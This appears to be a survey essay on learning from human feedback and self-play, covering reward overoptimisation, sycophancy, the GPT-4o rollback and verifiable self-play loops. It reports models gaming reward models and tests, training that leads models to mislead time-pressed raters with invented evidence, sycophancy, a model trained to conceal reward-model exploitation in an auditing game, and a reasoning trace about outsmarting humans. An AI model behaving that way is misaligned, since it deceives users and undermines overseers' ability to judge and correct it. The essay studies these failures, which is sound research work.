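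Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected for feedback. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and the smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9% to 46.1%. But the smaller model lost 1.2 points on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. Training on randomly selected conversations produced smaller gains, and even the larger model then lost 0.6 points on the difficult prompts.

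The replies in these conversations came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the models might have improved by copying them. To check this, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the replies directly, and its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9%. The improvement must therefore have come from the users' messages. But it also depends on how well the model understands those messages, because the model's own reading of a user's complaint determines which words to discourage.

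User feedback helps on some tasks but not others. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used the content of users' complaints as well as the fact that they had complained. This improved results on MTBench, a set of short questions written for testing, but not on the longer, more complex requests in WildBench. A brief complaint about a long answer may not identify which part was wrong.

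A user's edit to a model's output shows what the user wanted changed. It can serve as a comparison between the edited text and the original, as an example to imitate, or as a reward that is higher when the user changes less. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyses all three uses and finds that none is always best. A simple combination of the methods worked best in the paper's two test domains.

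## How human feedback can lose its independence

A preference label starts out independent of the policy because a person chose between two answers. Training can still undermine the label's value. The policy may find answers that the reward model overrates, or become good at persuading the people who judge it. Some raters also hand the judging to a language model that shares the policy's mistakes.

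### Overoptimising the reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy is optimised too hard against its reward model. They needed a true reward that they could consult as often as they liked, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the true reward with the gold model.

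Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The true reward then followed

R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

and under reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α describes the early gains, and β describes how fast the proxy's errors reduce them. Both curves rise, peak and fall. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the true reward is half of what it would be if the early rate of gain continued.

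Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. The true reward then peaks at 1.25, when d = 2.5. The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives the following values.

| Answers to choose from | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

Choosing among a million answers is hardly better than choosing among 16, although the proxy's own score keeps rising. The formula has some predictive power, since Gao and colleagues fitted it on values of n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it up to 60,000.

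Random errors in the proxy could not produce such a fall. If the proxy's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of score still adds half a point of true reward on average. A falling curve suggests that the policy is finding answers with systematically inflated scores, so the proxy lacks resistance.

In these experiments, the KL penalty only had the effect of stopping training early. A larger policy reached its peak at almost the same distance as a smaller one. Methods such as DPO, which drop the separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the true reward.

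### Larger reward models, ensembles and fresh labels

More comparisons raise the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a ceiling on the gain in true reward over the starting policy:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence allowed in training, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given request. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the best of that many random draws exceeds the average by roughly √(2 log(2pM)) standard deviations.

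With 300,000 comparisons and p at 1%, the ceiling is about 4.2 standard deviations. A thousand times as many comparisons would raise it by only a third. With 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm in the formula is 8.7, so it probably makes sense to stop training the policy once the divergence reaches about 8.7. Going further cannot raise the ceiling and only gives the policy more room to exploit the reward model.

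Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Peak true reward grew almost exactly with √(log M). The pattern held when random noise changed a third of the labels, though for the smallest proxies plain log M fitted about as well. The theory assumes that the pairs are chosen in advance and leaves open how much a developer gains by collecting new comparisons as the policy changes.

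Wolf and colleagues examined that case in their four-round simulation. After one round of labels, the policy's true score fell below zero once its divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergence, though some overoptimisation remained. A reward model of 160 million parameters did better than one of 70 million. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds was not significantly better than using the latest one, at least at the smaller size. With the larger models, an ensemble performed nearly as well as a single reward model trained on the pooled data.

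Ensembles help when their members make different mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that even reward models with different pretraining share some failures, which averaging cannot remove. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of evaluator models gave a smoother reward than a single one. Late in training, though, the group's reward kept rising while the policy's true accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell. The policy had apparently found outputs that all the evaluators wrongly rewarded. The survey by Liu and colleagues makes this plausible, since it reports that many reward models generalise poorly to unfamiliar subjects, difficulty levels and formats.

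Fresh human labels are therefore a better remedy than more copies of the old ones, provided that people judge the new answers correctly.

### Persuading the raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human feedback teaches language models to mislead people. The models either answered a two-choice question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for their answer, or wrote a program. The researchers gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer and 10 students who knew Python ten minutes to judge each program. They paid the raters more for correct verdicts and did not tell them whether an output came from the model before or after training.

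For the questions, one reward model was trained on human verdicts on similar arguments, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers. For programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests, which imitated the few simple tests people usually write.

| Training reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after (%) | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after (%) |
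|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Two easy program tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases. The raters used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on programs than before, so they had not become lazier. The trained model defended wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. Its programs were harder to read, so raters relied on tests, and its wrong programs could pass every test a rater wrote. One such program passed 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear structure made the mistake easy to find.

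The experiment has a serious flaw, however. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models did not see the passage during training, while the policy saw such a short extract that about 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. A policy in that position can increase its reward only by sounding right. To fix the setup, they used Chatbot Arena rewards, switched to a newer model that could read the whole passage, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared.

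When they left the text out again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text. They did not repeat the human study or the programming experiment, but they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming prompts.

Wen and colleagues replied, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that many developers truncate text, and that withholding the passage from a reward model simulates people who have no time to check a long source. That fairly describes some labelling work, but the reply concedes the main criticism. The study is good evidence that raters with little time are easy to mislead once training rewards persuasion, but weak evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead when the judge has the facts and the policy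 could earn the reward by being right.

### Sycophancy

A model can also please raters by agreeing with them, which researchers call sycophancy. If a user asks for the sum of the primes below 20 and adds, "I think it's 78," a sycophantic model would agree, even though the correct sum is 77.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a small bias in the ratings grows. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the user's error. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over those answers and m₀ the average over answers that correct the user, where r is the reward and β the weight of the KL penalty. The best policy then agrees more often by

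p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

If the model agrees with the error 30% of the time at first and agreement always earns 0.5 more reward, its agreement rate rises to 41% with β = 1 and to 98% with β = 0.1. If the model never agrees at first, p = 0 and the rate stays at 0.

To measure how common such a bias is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers increased sycophancy on these questions and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

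Experiments with users point to a similar bias. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted the sycophantic model more. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, while vague and misleading language became more common.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and tested how often it stayed accurate when a simulated user kept pressing a wrong answer. It did so 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to flatter and agree. They then had about 400 people discuss policy questions or revise emails with these assistants. People found the accuracy-first assistant less respectful and less satisfying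 than the others, though the final emails were about equally good with all of them. The instructions probably changed the assistant's tone as well as its honesty, so people may have disliked its manner more than its accuracy.

Heavy flattery had no significant advantage over the default assistant in that study. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that ratings of warmth peaked at mild validation and usually fell when answers became fawning. Training on human ratings would probably push a model towards gentle agreement rather than open flattery. Gentle agreement is still a concern because it is harder to notice, and the default assistant already sided with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark.

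### The GPT-4o rollback

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The ratings therefore probably contributed, though OpenAI did not isolate their effect. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

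User approval also influenced the decision to release the model. Before the launch, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users and got good results on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went with the users' verdict, which it later called the wrong decision. User approval was unlikely to reveal the problem because it had helped to cause it.

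Users also rated answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this produces more sycophancy than using separate raters would, since a person who holds a mistaken belief may reward an answer that agrees with it. The GPT-4o episode is consistent with the conjecture but doesn't test it.

### Raters who rely on AI

Raters can pass off a model's judgement as their own. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had paid online workers for written answers. Forty-four of those 100 had noticed workers using language models. Researchers with more than five years' experience noticed it more often, so some of the less experienced ones may have missed it. The paper also cites an estimate that 30 to 40% of crowdworkers use language models to produce text, and a study in which 34% of participants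 on one platform admitted doing so.

These figures concern written answers. Choosing between two responses takes a single click, which removes some of the temptation to use AI but also most of the signs that someone has. The researchers in the survey had mainly relied on suspiciously fast work and a typical AI writing style, which a click can't show. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) therefore looks for unreliable labellers without using known right answers. It tests its method on real preference comparisons and toxicity labels, but with a simulated mixture of good and bad labellers.

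Raters who copy a chatbot's answers can reverse the majority preference even when they are a minority. Suppose people pick the better of two explanations 60% of the time, while a popular chatbot always picks the worse one because it has the same biases as the policy. If a third of the raters copy the chatbot, the better explanation wins only 40% of the comparisons. The reward model then learns the wrong ranking, and collecting more labels in the same way reinforces the error.

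Even if raters never consult a model while working, their earlier use of one may affect their judgments. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that exposure to sycophantic AI changes how people experience conversations with each other. People who come to expect constant validation may like honest replies less. The study doesn't measure preference labels, so any effect on training is speculative.

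Human feedback can also lose its independence through public leaderboards. Wen and colleagues note that companies use Chatbot Arena ratings to evaluate, train and advertise their models, although the voters are often untrained, anonymous and quick. A developer who trains on such votes and then reports the rating is using much the same judgement to train the model and to evaluate it.

Choosing which version to publish can also inflate a rating. Suppose a developer privately tests ten equally good versions and publishes only the highest rating. If the error in each rating has a standard deviation of 10 points, the published rating will be about 15 points too high on average. More votes would shrink this error, but they would not correct for a version that suits the voters' taste in length or tone. This example is hypothetical and doesn't measure the distortion on any actual leaderboard.

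### Better raters and better evidence

Expert raters help mainly by making rating errors independent of the policy's errors again, because experts are less likely to share its misconceptions. OpenAI's testers sensed a problem that ordinary users had missed. Experts help less when they have too little time, as the study by Wen and colleagues showed with Python programmers. The reference answers in that study's reading task came from three to five people working without a time limit. Raters who did not write the prompt should also help if the conjecture about shared beliefs is right.

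Tools can make up for some missing expertise. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduced a set of reward models, found that people with language models and other tools produced better preference data than people alone, particularly on tasks with objectively right answers. It also found that different language models had strong biases as annotators. It therefore matters whether a tool gives the rater evidence or a verdict. Running a program shows the rater how it behaves, whatever the policy claims about it, but a chatbot asked which program is better may repeat the policy's own mistake.

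Evidence works best when it comes from somewhere other than the answer being judged. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that only checking can distinguish an answer that is sourced from one that just looks sourced, and that preference pipelines skip this expensive step. In the repaired reading experiment, a program did a cheap version of this check. It marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the passage word for word, so inventing quotations no longer helped the policy. This makes the feedback somewhat harder to game, but only for claims that the program can check. A genuine quotation can still be used to support a bad argument, and Wen and colleagues' policy wrote incorrect programs that passed its raters' tests.

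Warning people is less effective. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed what users thought of a chatbot without reducing its effect on them.

### Waiting for results and auditing blind

A rater who judges advice a month later can see whether it worked. The delay mainly makes ratings harder to sway, since a persuasive explanation doesn't make a faulty program run. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. But satisfaction is still an opinion, and a user who acted on bad advice may never learn that better advice existed. An observed outcome, such as whether a repair held, is stronger evidence.

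Delay can also make feedback outdated. From one month's answers to the next, Meta's reward model lost most of its ability to predict people's choices. Labels that take a month to arrive may therefore describe a policy that no longer exists, so they are probably more useful for checking and correcting quick labels than for replacing them.

One kind of blind audit hides from raters which model wrote an answer, as Wen and colleagues did. This removes loyalty to a brand or version, but their raters were still just as open to persuasion. In a stricter audit, investigators try to find out what is wrong with a model without being told what its developers did to it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which four teams examined a model that its developers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models and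 to conceal this. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a replica of the model so that others can compare auditing methods.

An audit of this kind resists gaming as long as its findings stay out of the reward. Once developers train the policy on the auditors' complaints, it can learn to satisfy the auditors as it did the raters. The correction that Shapira and colleagues propose has the same weakness. It subtracts a penalty from the reward when the policy agrees with a user's error. This is the smallest change that prevents sycophancy from growing, but it needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy trained against that detector may learn to agree in ways it misses.

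Another weakness of automatic audits is that success on planted faults may not carry over to faults that training produces by accident. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. A similar probe had detected a deliberately sabotaged programming model almost perfectly, but theirs did little better than chance on the model they had trained.

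### When raters cannot check the answer

All these remedies assume that somebody can eventually tell a good answer from a bad one. If nobody can, raters have to go by how an answer reads, which is what training improves. Little signal may then be left, as measured by J from earlier, the chance that a judge passes a right answer minus the chance that it passes a wrong one. Raters in the Chatbot Arena setting approved 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards. Even if they had approved every right answer, J would have fallen from 0.53 to 0.30.

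Adding raters may then make the combined judgment less accurate. In the setting with the highest error rate, raters were right 41.5% of the time after training, which is worse than a coin flip. If five such raters judged each answer independently, their majority would be right only 34% of the time.

Developers can divide a task into parts that people can check, or have a second model argue against the answer in front of the rater. Both approaches help only if the rater can follow the parts or the argument. If the rater can't, preferences are still good evidence of which explanation people find clearer or more pleasant, and a developer can reasonably train on them for that purpose. To determine whether an explanation is true, the developer needs a judge whose verdict doesn't depend on how convincing the explanation sounds.

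## Self-play checked by rules, programs, proofs and documents

The rules of a board game provide such a judge. AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, without imitating human games. One neural network chose the moves for both sides. When a game ended, a short program applied the rules and recorded the result z as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2025) counts AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo among the first systems to reach superhuman strength at Go.

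For each position, the network gives every legal move a probability p and estimates the final result as v. A search then plays out possible continuations and produces a better set of move probabilities, π. After the game, training reduces

(z − v)² − Σ π · log p

The first term pulls the estimate towards the actual result, and the second pulls the network's moves towards those the search favoured. The search relies on the network's own estimates, so π is mostly self-generated, but z is not. If the network overrates a certain kind of position, it loses games from those positions, and the first term lowers its estimate of them.

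The result is independent in all three senses. It comes from the rules of the game, which don't depend on the network's weights. A program that counts territory on a Go board makes no mistakes, so it can't share the network's errors. The result also resists manipulation, because only legal moves can change it. Two copies of the network can't collude to increase their combined reward, since one side's win is the other side's loss. However, the result only shows who won the game. A bad move can still win if the opponent misses the refutation, and two players with the same weights may both miss it.

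Language tasks, unlike board games, have no final position to score. Even when right answers exist, self-play in language usually has the model invent new problems, which come with no answer key. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) decide against having the proposer (the role that writes the problem) also supply the solution. The proposer and the solver usually start from the same network, and in their experiments share weights, so neither answer deserves more trust than the other. For example, a proposer that counts 1 as a prime would give the sum of the primes below 20 as 78 instead of 77, and that error would go into the answer key.

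### Absolute Zero

Zhao and colleagues get round this by restricting the model to questions that a computer can answer by running a program. Each task consists of a program, an input, and the output the program returns for that input. In the simplest kind of task, one round goes as follows.

1. The proposer sees a few earlier tasks and writes a new program and an input, under instructions to make them different from the examples.
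2. A Python executor runs the program. It rejects the task if the program crashes, uses a package from a list of risky ones, or returns different outputs on two runs. Otherwise the output becomes the answer key, and the task joins a store of examples for later rounds.
3. The solver, which is the same model with a different prompt, sees the program and the input and predicts the output. A correct prediction earns 1, a wrong but readable one −0.5, and an unreadable one −1.
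4. The proposer's reward depends on the share s of the solver's attempts that succeed. It is 0 if s is 0 or 1, and 1 − s otherwise.
5. A reinforcement-learning update adjusts the shared weights for both roles.

The loop needs no collection of problems to start. Zhao and colleagues seeded it with a single program that returns its input unchanged, and they note that the loop could have started without that program.

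In two other kinds of task, the solver has to find the input or the program. In the first, the solver might be given a program that adds up the primes below n, along with the output 77, and have to find an input that produces it. The executor runs the program on the solver's answer and accepts any input that produces 77, so 20, 21, 22 and 23 are all correct. In the second, the solver is given some inputs and outputs with a short description and has to write the program, which the executor tests on further, unseen pairs. The update compares each reward with the average for its own role and kind of task, so there are six averages for the two roles and three kinds of task.

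The outside information is what Python does with a given program. If the proposer writes a program that counts 1 as a prime and the executor returns 78, then 78 is the right answer, because the question asks what this program returns. The proposer's misconception therefore can't put a wrong answer in the key, but the executor doesn't correct the misconception either. Correcting it would require a task about primes themselves, with a program that somebody had checked.

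Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, an open model specialised in programming. Its average score rose from 56.6% to 61.6% over three coding benchmarks, and from 23.9% to 39.1% over six mathematics benchmarks. The mathematics gain is more surprising because the model had practised only on its own programming tasks. The mean of the two averages, 50.4%, was 1.8 points above that of the best earlier model of the same size, which had trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems.

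That model had started from the general-purpose version of Qwen2.5-7B, though. When Zhao and colleagues started from the same version, they reached 46.8%, 1.8 points below that model's score. The record is therefore partly due to the choice of starting model, and it is fairer to conclude that self-made tasks came close to curated ones. Among the coder models, gains grew with size, from 5.7 points at three billion parameters to 13.2 at fourteen billion. A Llama model with eight billion parameters gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from an existing method that used human-made problems.

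Most of the benefit seems to come from the checked practice and its variety, and little from learning to write better tasks. On the general-purpose model, leaving the proposer untrained lowered the score by 1.4 points, whereas dropping two of the three kinds of task lowered it by 3.5. The executor does not constrain the model's reasoning as long as the answer is right. The Llama model produced one chain of reasoning in which the stated aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such training still needs oversight.

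### The same loop without an executor

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar loop for mathematics, but without the executor. A proposer (the "Challenger") and a solver start as copies of one model and train in turn. The proposer writes 8,000 questions per round, and the solver answers each one ten times. If three to seven of the ten answers agree, the question goes into the training set, and the solver trains to give the most common answer. The only outside input is an instruction to write mathematics questions.

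The proposer's reward is 1 − 2|s − ½|, minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. The variable s is the share of answers that match the most common one, so it measures agreement and doesn't directly measure correctness. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues use a cruder rule for self-generated mathematics questions, which gives a reward of 1 unless the answers are all the same or all different. The table compares the three rules for ten attempts.

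| Attempts counted as correct | Absolute Zero | R-Zero, before the penalty | Self-Questioning Language Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three papers describe tasks of medium difficulty as the goal, but only R-Zero's reward formula peaks there. Absolute Zero gives the highest reward for tasks that the solver almost never gets right. This is reasonable when an executor guarantees that an answer exists. Without an executor, a badly worded question can split the solver's answers evenly and earn the proposer the full reward.

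To check the labels, Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and compared the solver's majority answers with GPT-4o's, which they treated as correct. The labels were 79% correct in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The first-round solver scored 59% on the first round's questions but only 47% on the third round's, which shows that the questions had become harder. The 16-point drop in label accuracy is too large to be chance with 200 questions per round. Some of it could still come from GPT-4o's own mistakes, which presumably also become more common on harder questions.

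For a while, performance held up better than label quality. The four-billion-parameter model's average on mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6% to 49.1% over 45 training steps, then fell to 46.5% at step 60. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked at step 15. Huang and colleagues describe this as a collapse, but all the models stayed well above their starting scores, so it is much milder than the collapses Shafayat and colleagues saw under majority voting. Nobody continued the runs, so it may be an earlier stage of the same kind of collapse.

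R-Zero also did better than Absolute Zero on mathematics in Huang and colleagues' own comparison, by 49.9% to 46.4% with the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and by 53.7% to 52.7% with the eight-billion one. This counts against any simple rule that a more independent signal gives better results. But R-Zero had practised mathematics while Absolute Zero had practised predicting programs, and the models were compared after 45 steps, when the smaller R-Zero model was at its best. Over a few dozen steps, relevant questions with labels that are 70% right may well help more than perfectly labelled questions about something else. R-Zero's falling label accuracy becomes a bigger problem the longer the loop runs.

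Early gains from training on self-made labels can also have little to do with the labels. In experiments by Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, majority voting on self-made problems raised a three-billion-parameter model from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations. Rewarding the model only for using the right answer format raised it to 82.6% and 55.3%. About 70% of the improvement on the equations therefore did not depend on judging which answers were correct.

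### Language games

Language models can also recover AlphaZero's advantage by playing games that have rules. *SPIRAL* (2025) trains a model by self-play on multi-turn, zero-sum text games, using environments that the TextArena team maintains. As in Go, the outside information is which moves are legal and who won, so a model can't turn a loss into a win by arguing persuasively for its position.

However, the developer doesn't usually care about the game itself. *SPIRAL* treats play as a way to improve general reasoning, which a game's rules can't check. A card game may reward careful estimates of probability, which are useful elsewhere, or a trick that works only in that game. Absolute Zero's gains in mathematics show that skills can carry over from checked tasks to unchecked ones, but someone has to test for that transfer separately each time. Debate is also zero-sum, but it has no rules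 that determine the winner, so it needs a judge.

### Questions from documents

Games and programs can't supply facts such as the date a bridge opened. For those, self-play needs outside information in the form of text the model hasn't already learned. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes SPICE, which retrieves passages from a large collection of documents and has the model make reasoning tasks from them, with answers grounded in the passages.

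If the solver has to answer without the passage, the proposer has information that the solver lacks, even though both are the same model. For example, if the passage gives a date as 1912 and the solver answers 1911, the reward can teach the solver the right date.

An answer taken from a document is less reliable than one produced by running a program. Documents contain errors, and the proposer can misread them. If it misreads a table, the answer key will contain a wrong figure attributed to a real document. A developer can reduce this risk by allowing only answers that appear word for word in the text, but this makes the questions easier.

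Outside text can also influence which questions the proposer writes without establishing their answers. R-Few, which the same paper proposes, keeps R-Zero's loop but shows the proposer a few human-written problems as examples of sensible questions and mixes some human problems into the solver's practice.

### Conjectures and proofs

In theorem proving, the model can invent the problems and still have every solution checked completely. Zhao and colleagues cite Minimo, a 2024 system that uses reinforcement learning to train one agent to propose conjectures in a formal language and another to prove them. The outside information is the verdict of a proof checker, which accepts a proof only if every step follows.

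Self-play suits proof checkers unusually well. When a model writes a conjecture directly in the formal language, no translation is needed, so the checker can't certify a mistranslated problem. The loop also doesn't need an answer key, because the proof itself supplies the evidence. Chen and colleagues observe in their survey that such a system can run indefinitely without accepting a false improvement.

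A failed proof attempt gives much less information than a successful one. The conjecture may be false, or true but too hard for the prover, and the checker can't show which unless the prover also disproves it. The checker also doesn't test whether a theorem is worth proving. A proposer could fill the training set with thousands of valid variations on 2 + 3 = 5. To prevent this, the loop needs another signal for the proposer. The usual signal is the task's difficulty for the current solver, which again comes from the model, so the choice of what to prove may not be judged independently even though the proofs are.

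### Human demonstrations as a fixed target

SPIN uses human-written answers in place of a judge. In each round, the previous version of the model answers requests that people have already answered. The new version then trains to make the human answer more likely relative to the previous version's answer. The loss has the same form as in direct preference optimization, with the human answer always labeled "chosen" and the model's always "rejected".

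The opponent improves as the model does, but the target is always the same human answers. Once the model's answers follow the same distribution as the human ones, the push towards human answers and the push away from the model's own cancel out on average, and the model stops improving. Chen and colleagues note that SPIN provably converges to this point. This makes the method stable, but it also means that a model can't learn from it to write better answers than the demonstrators.

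SPIN also doesn't check which answer is right. If a human demonstration gives the sum of the primes below 20 as 78, and the model correctly answers 77, SPIN trains the model towards 78. The demonstrations are independent in origin and the model can't influence them, but it learns their errors. The human answers are therefore data to imitate, and the "game" gets more out of them than a single pass of fine-tuning would.

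### Systems from 2026

*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) extends the range of questions that a program can settle to include those about cause and effect, such as how big a tumour would have been if the patient had taken a certain drug. Nobody can observe the answer, because the patient didn't take the drug. Instead, a language model writes a small simulated world as a Python program, in which each variable depends on others by an explicit rule. Running the program with the drug switched on and everything else unchanged gives the exact answer for that world.

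The model builds the simulator one variable at a time and checks it after each addition, because programs written all at once fail more often as they get larger. The training programs mostly use variables with nonsense names, so that the model can't rely on its medical knowledge. These programs also can't be wrong about the systems they simulate, because those systems are imaginary, an advantage similar to one in Absolute Zero.

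A simulator of a real system can be wrong about that system. Astorga and colleagues tested how well Qwen2.5-7B could turn existing knowledge into programs, comparing the results with a manually checked version. For a clinical scale of stroke severity, the model produced a correct program in 52 of 100 trials when it worked step by step, and in 20 when it wrote the program in one go. On two standard examples of causal networks, the step-by-step method succeeded in 84 and 74 trials. Some of the failed programs won't run, but the more troublesome ones run normally and give exact answers about the wrong causal structure.

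The highest scores among these systems come from optimisation, the branch of mathematics that deals with problems such as routing delivery vans at the lowest cost. Here the judge can be an optimisation solver, standard software that computes the best solution to a formally stated problem. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) uses one as the judge in a proposer-solver loop called OPT-Zero. Without any expert-annotated training data, OPT-Zero answered 90.3% of the problems in six benchmarks correctly on the first attempt. This is comparable to StepORLM, one of the best systems in the field, and better than most methods that use annotated data. Adding a small set of problems with known optimal values raised OPT-Zero's average score above the scores of all previous methods.

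One of its side experiments suggests that a good judge isn't enough if the reward makes poor use of the verdict. When the researchers gave the solver role a plain right-or-wrong reward, the average score fell to 79.9%, almost the same as the 79.8% that OPT-Zero reached without training the solver. On the benchmark where the simple reward did worst, the score was 24.3%, compared with 45.0% without solver training and 58.6% with the full method. The optimisation software was the same throughout.

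*Dr. Zero* (2026) applies self-play to agents that answer questions by searching. The proposer writes questions that require several searches and have answers the loop can verify, and it adjusts them to the solver's current ability. The retrieved text supplies the outside information, as in SPICE. Without any curated questions, the resulting agents matched or exceeded strong supervised agents. The method should suit open-domain questions, since a model working only from memory soon runs out of new facts to ask about.

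### Wrong programs that pass

Running a program reliably shows what it does on a particular input, but most tasks check correctness with only a handful of tests, which an incorrect program can pass. For example, if the task is to sum the primes below n, a program that adds 2 and every odd number from 3 up to the limit gives the right answer for every limit up to 9. It first fails at 10, because it includes 9.

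Suppose a model writes 16 programs, of which four are correct, ten use the odd-number shortcut and two crash. If all the tests use limits below 10, 14 programs pass. Each of them gets an advantage of +0.38, and each crash gets −2.65. The update trains the model to avoid crashes but not to favour correct programs over the shortcut. Adding one test with a limit of 20 makes the shortcut fail, because it returns 101 when the answer is 77. Each correct program then gets +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58.

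More tests help, but how much they help depends on whether their errors are independent, as it does with judges. If each test has a 10% chance of catching a particular wrong program, and the tests are independent, the program passes ten of them 35% of the time and fifty of them 0.5% of the time. But if all fifty use limits below 10, the shortcut passes every time.

This is a particular concern when the model writes the tests. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues have the proposer write a programming problem with five unit tests, and reward the solver for the share of tests it passes. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B improved from 32.0% to 39.1% on 123 problems from Codeforces, a competitive-programming site, or about nine more problems solved. Python runs the tests, but the proposer supplies the expected outputs. If the task is to sum the primes up to 20, a proposer that counts 1 as a prime will give 78 instead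 of 77, and a correct program will fail. Absolute Zero instead gets the expected output by running the program. Chen and colleagues' survey mentions the same weakness in systems that write code and tests together, where the tests tend to fit the faulty code.

Absolute Zero also has a small flaw in how it screens out random programs. Its executor runs each proposed program twice to check that the output doesn't vary. A program that returns 0 or 1 at random gives the same output both times half the time, so it has an even chance of being accepted with a meaningless answer key. More runs would make this rarer but use more compute.

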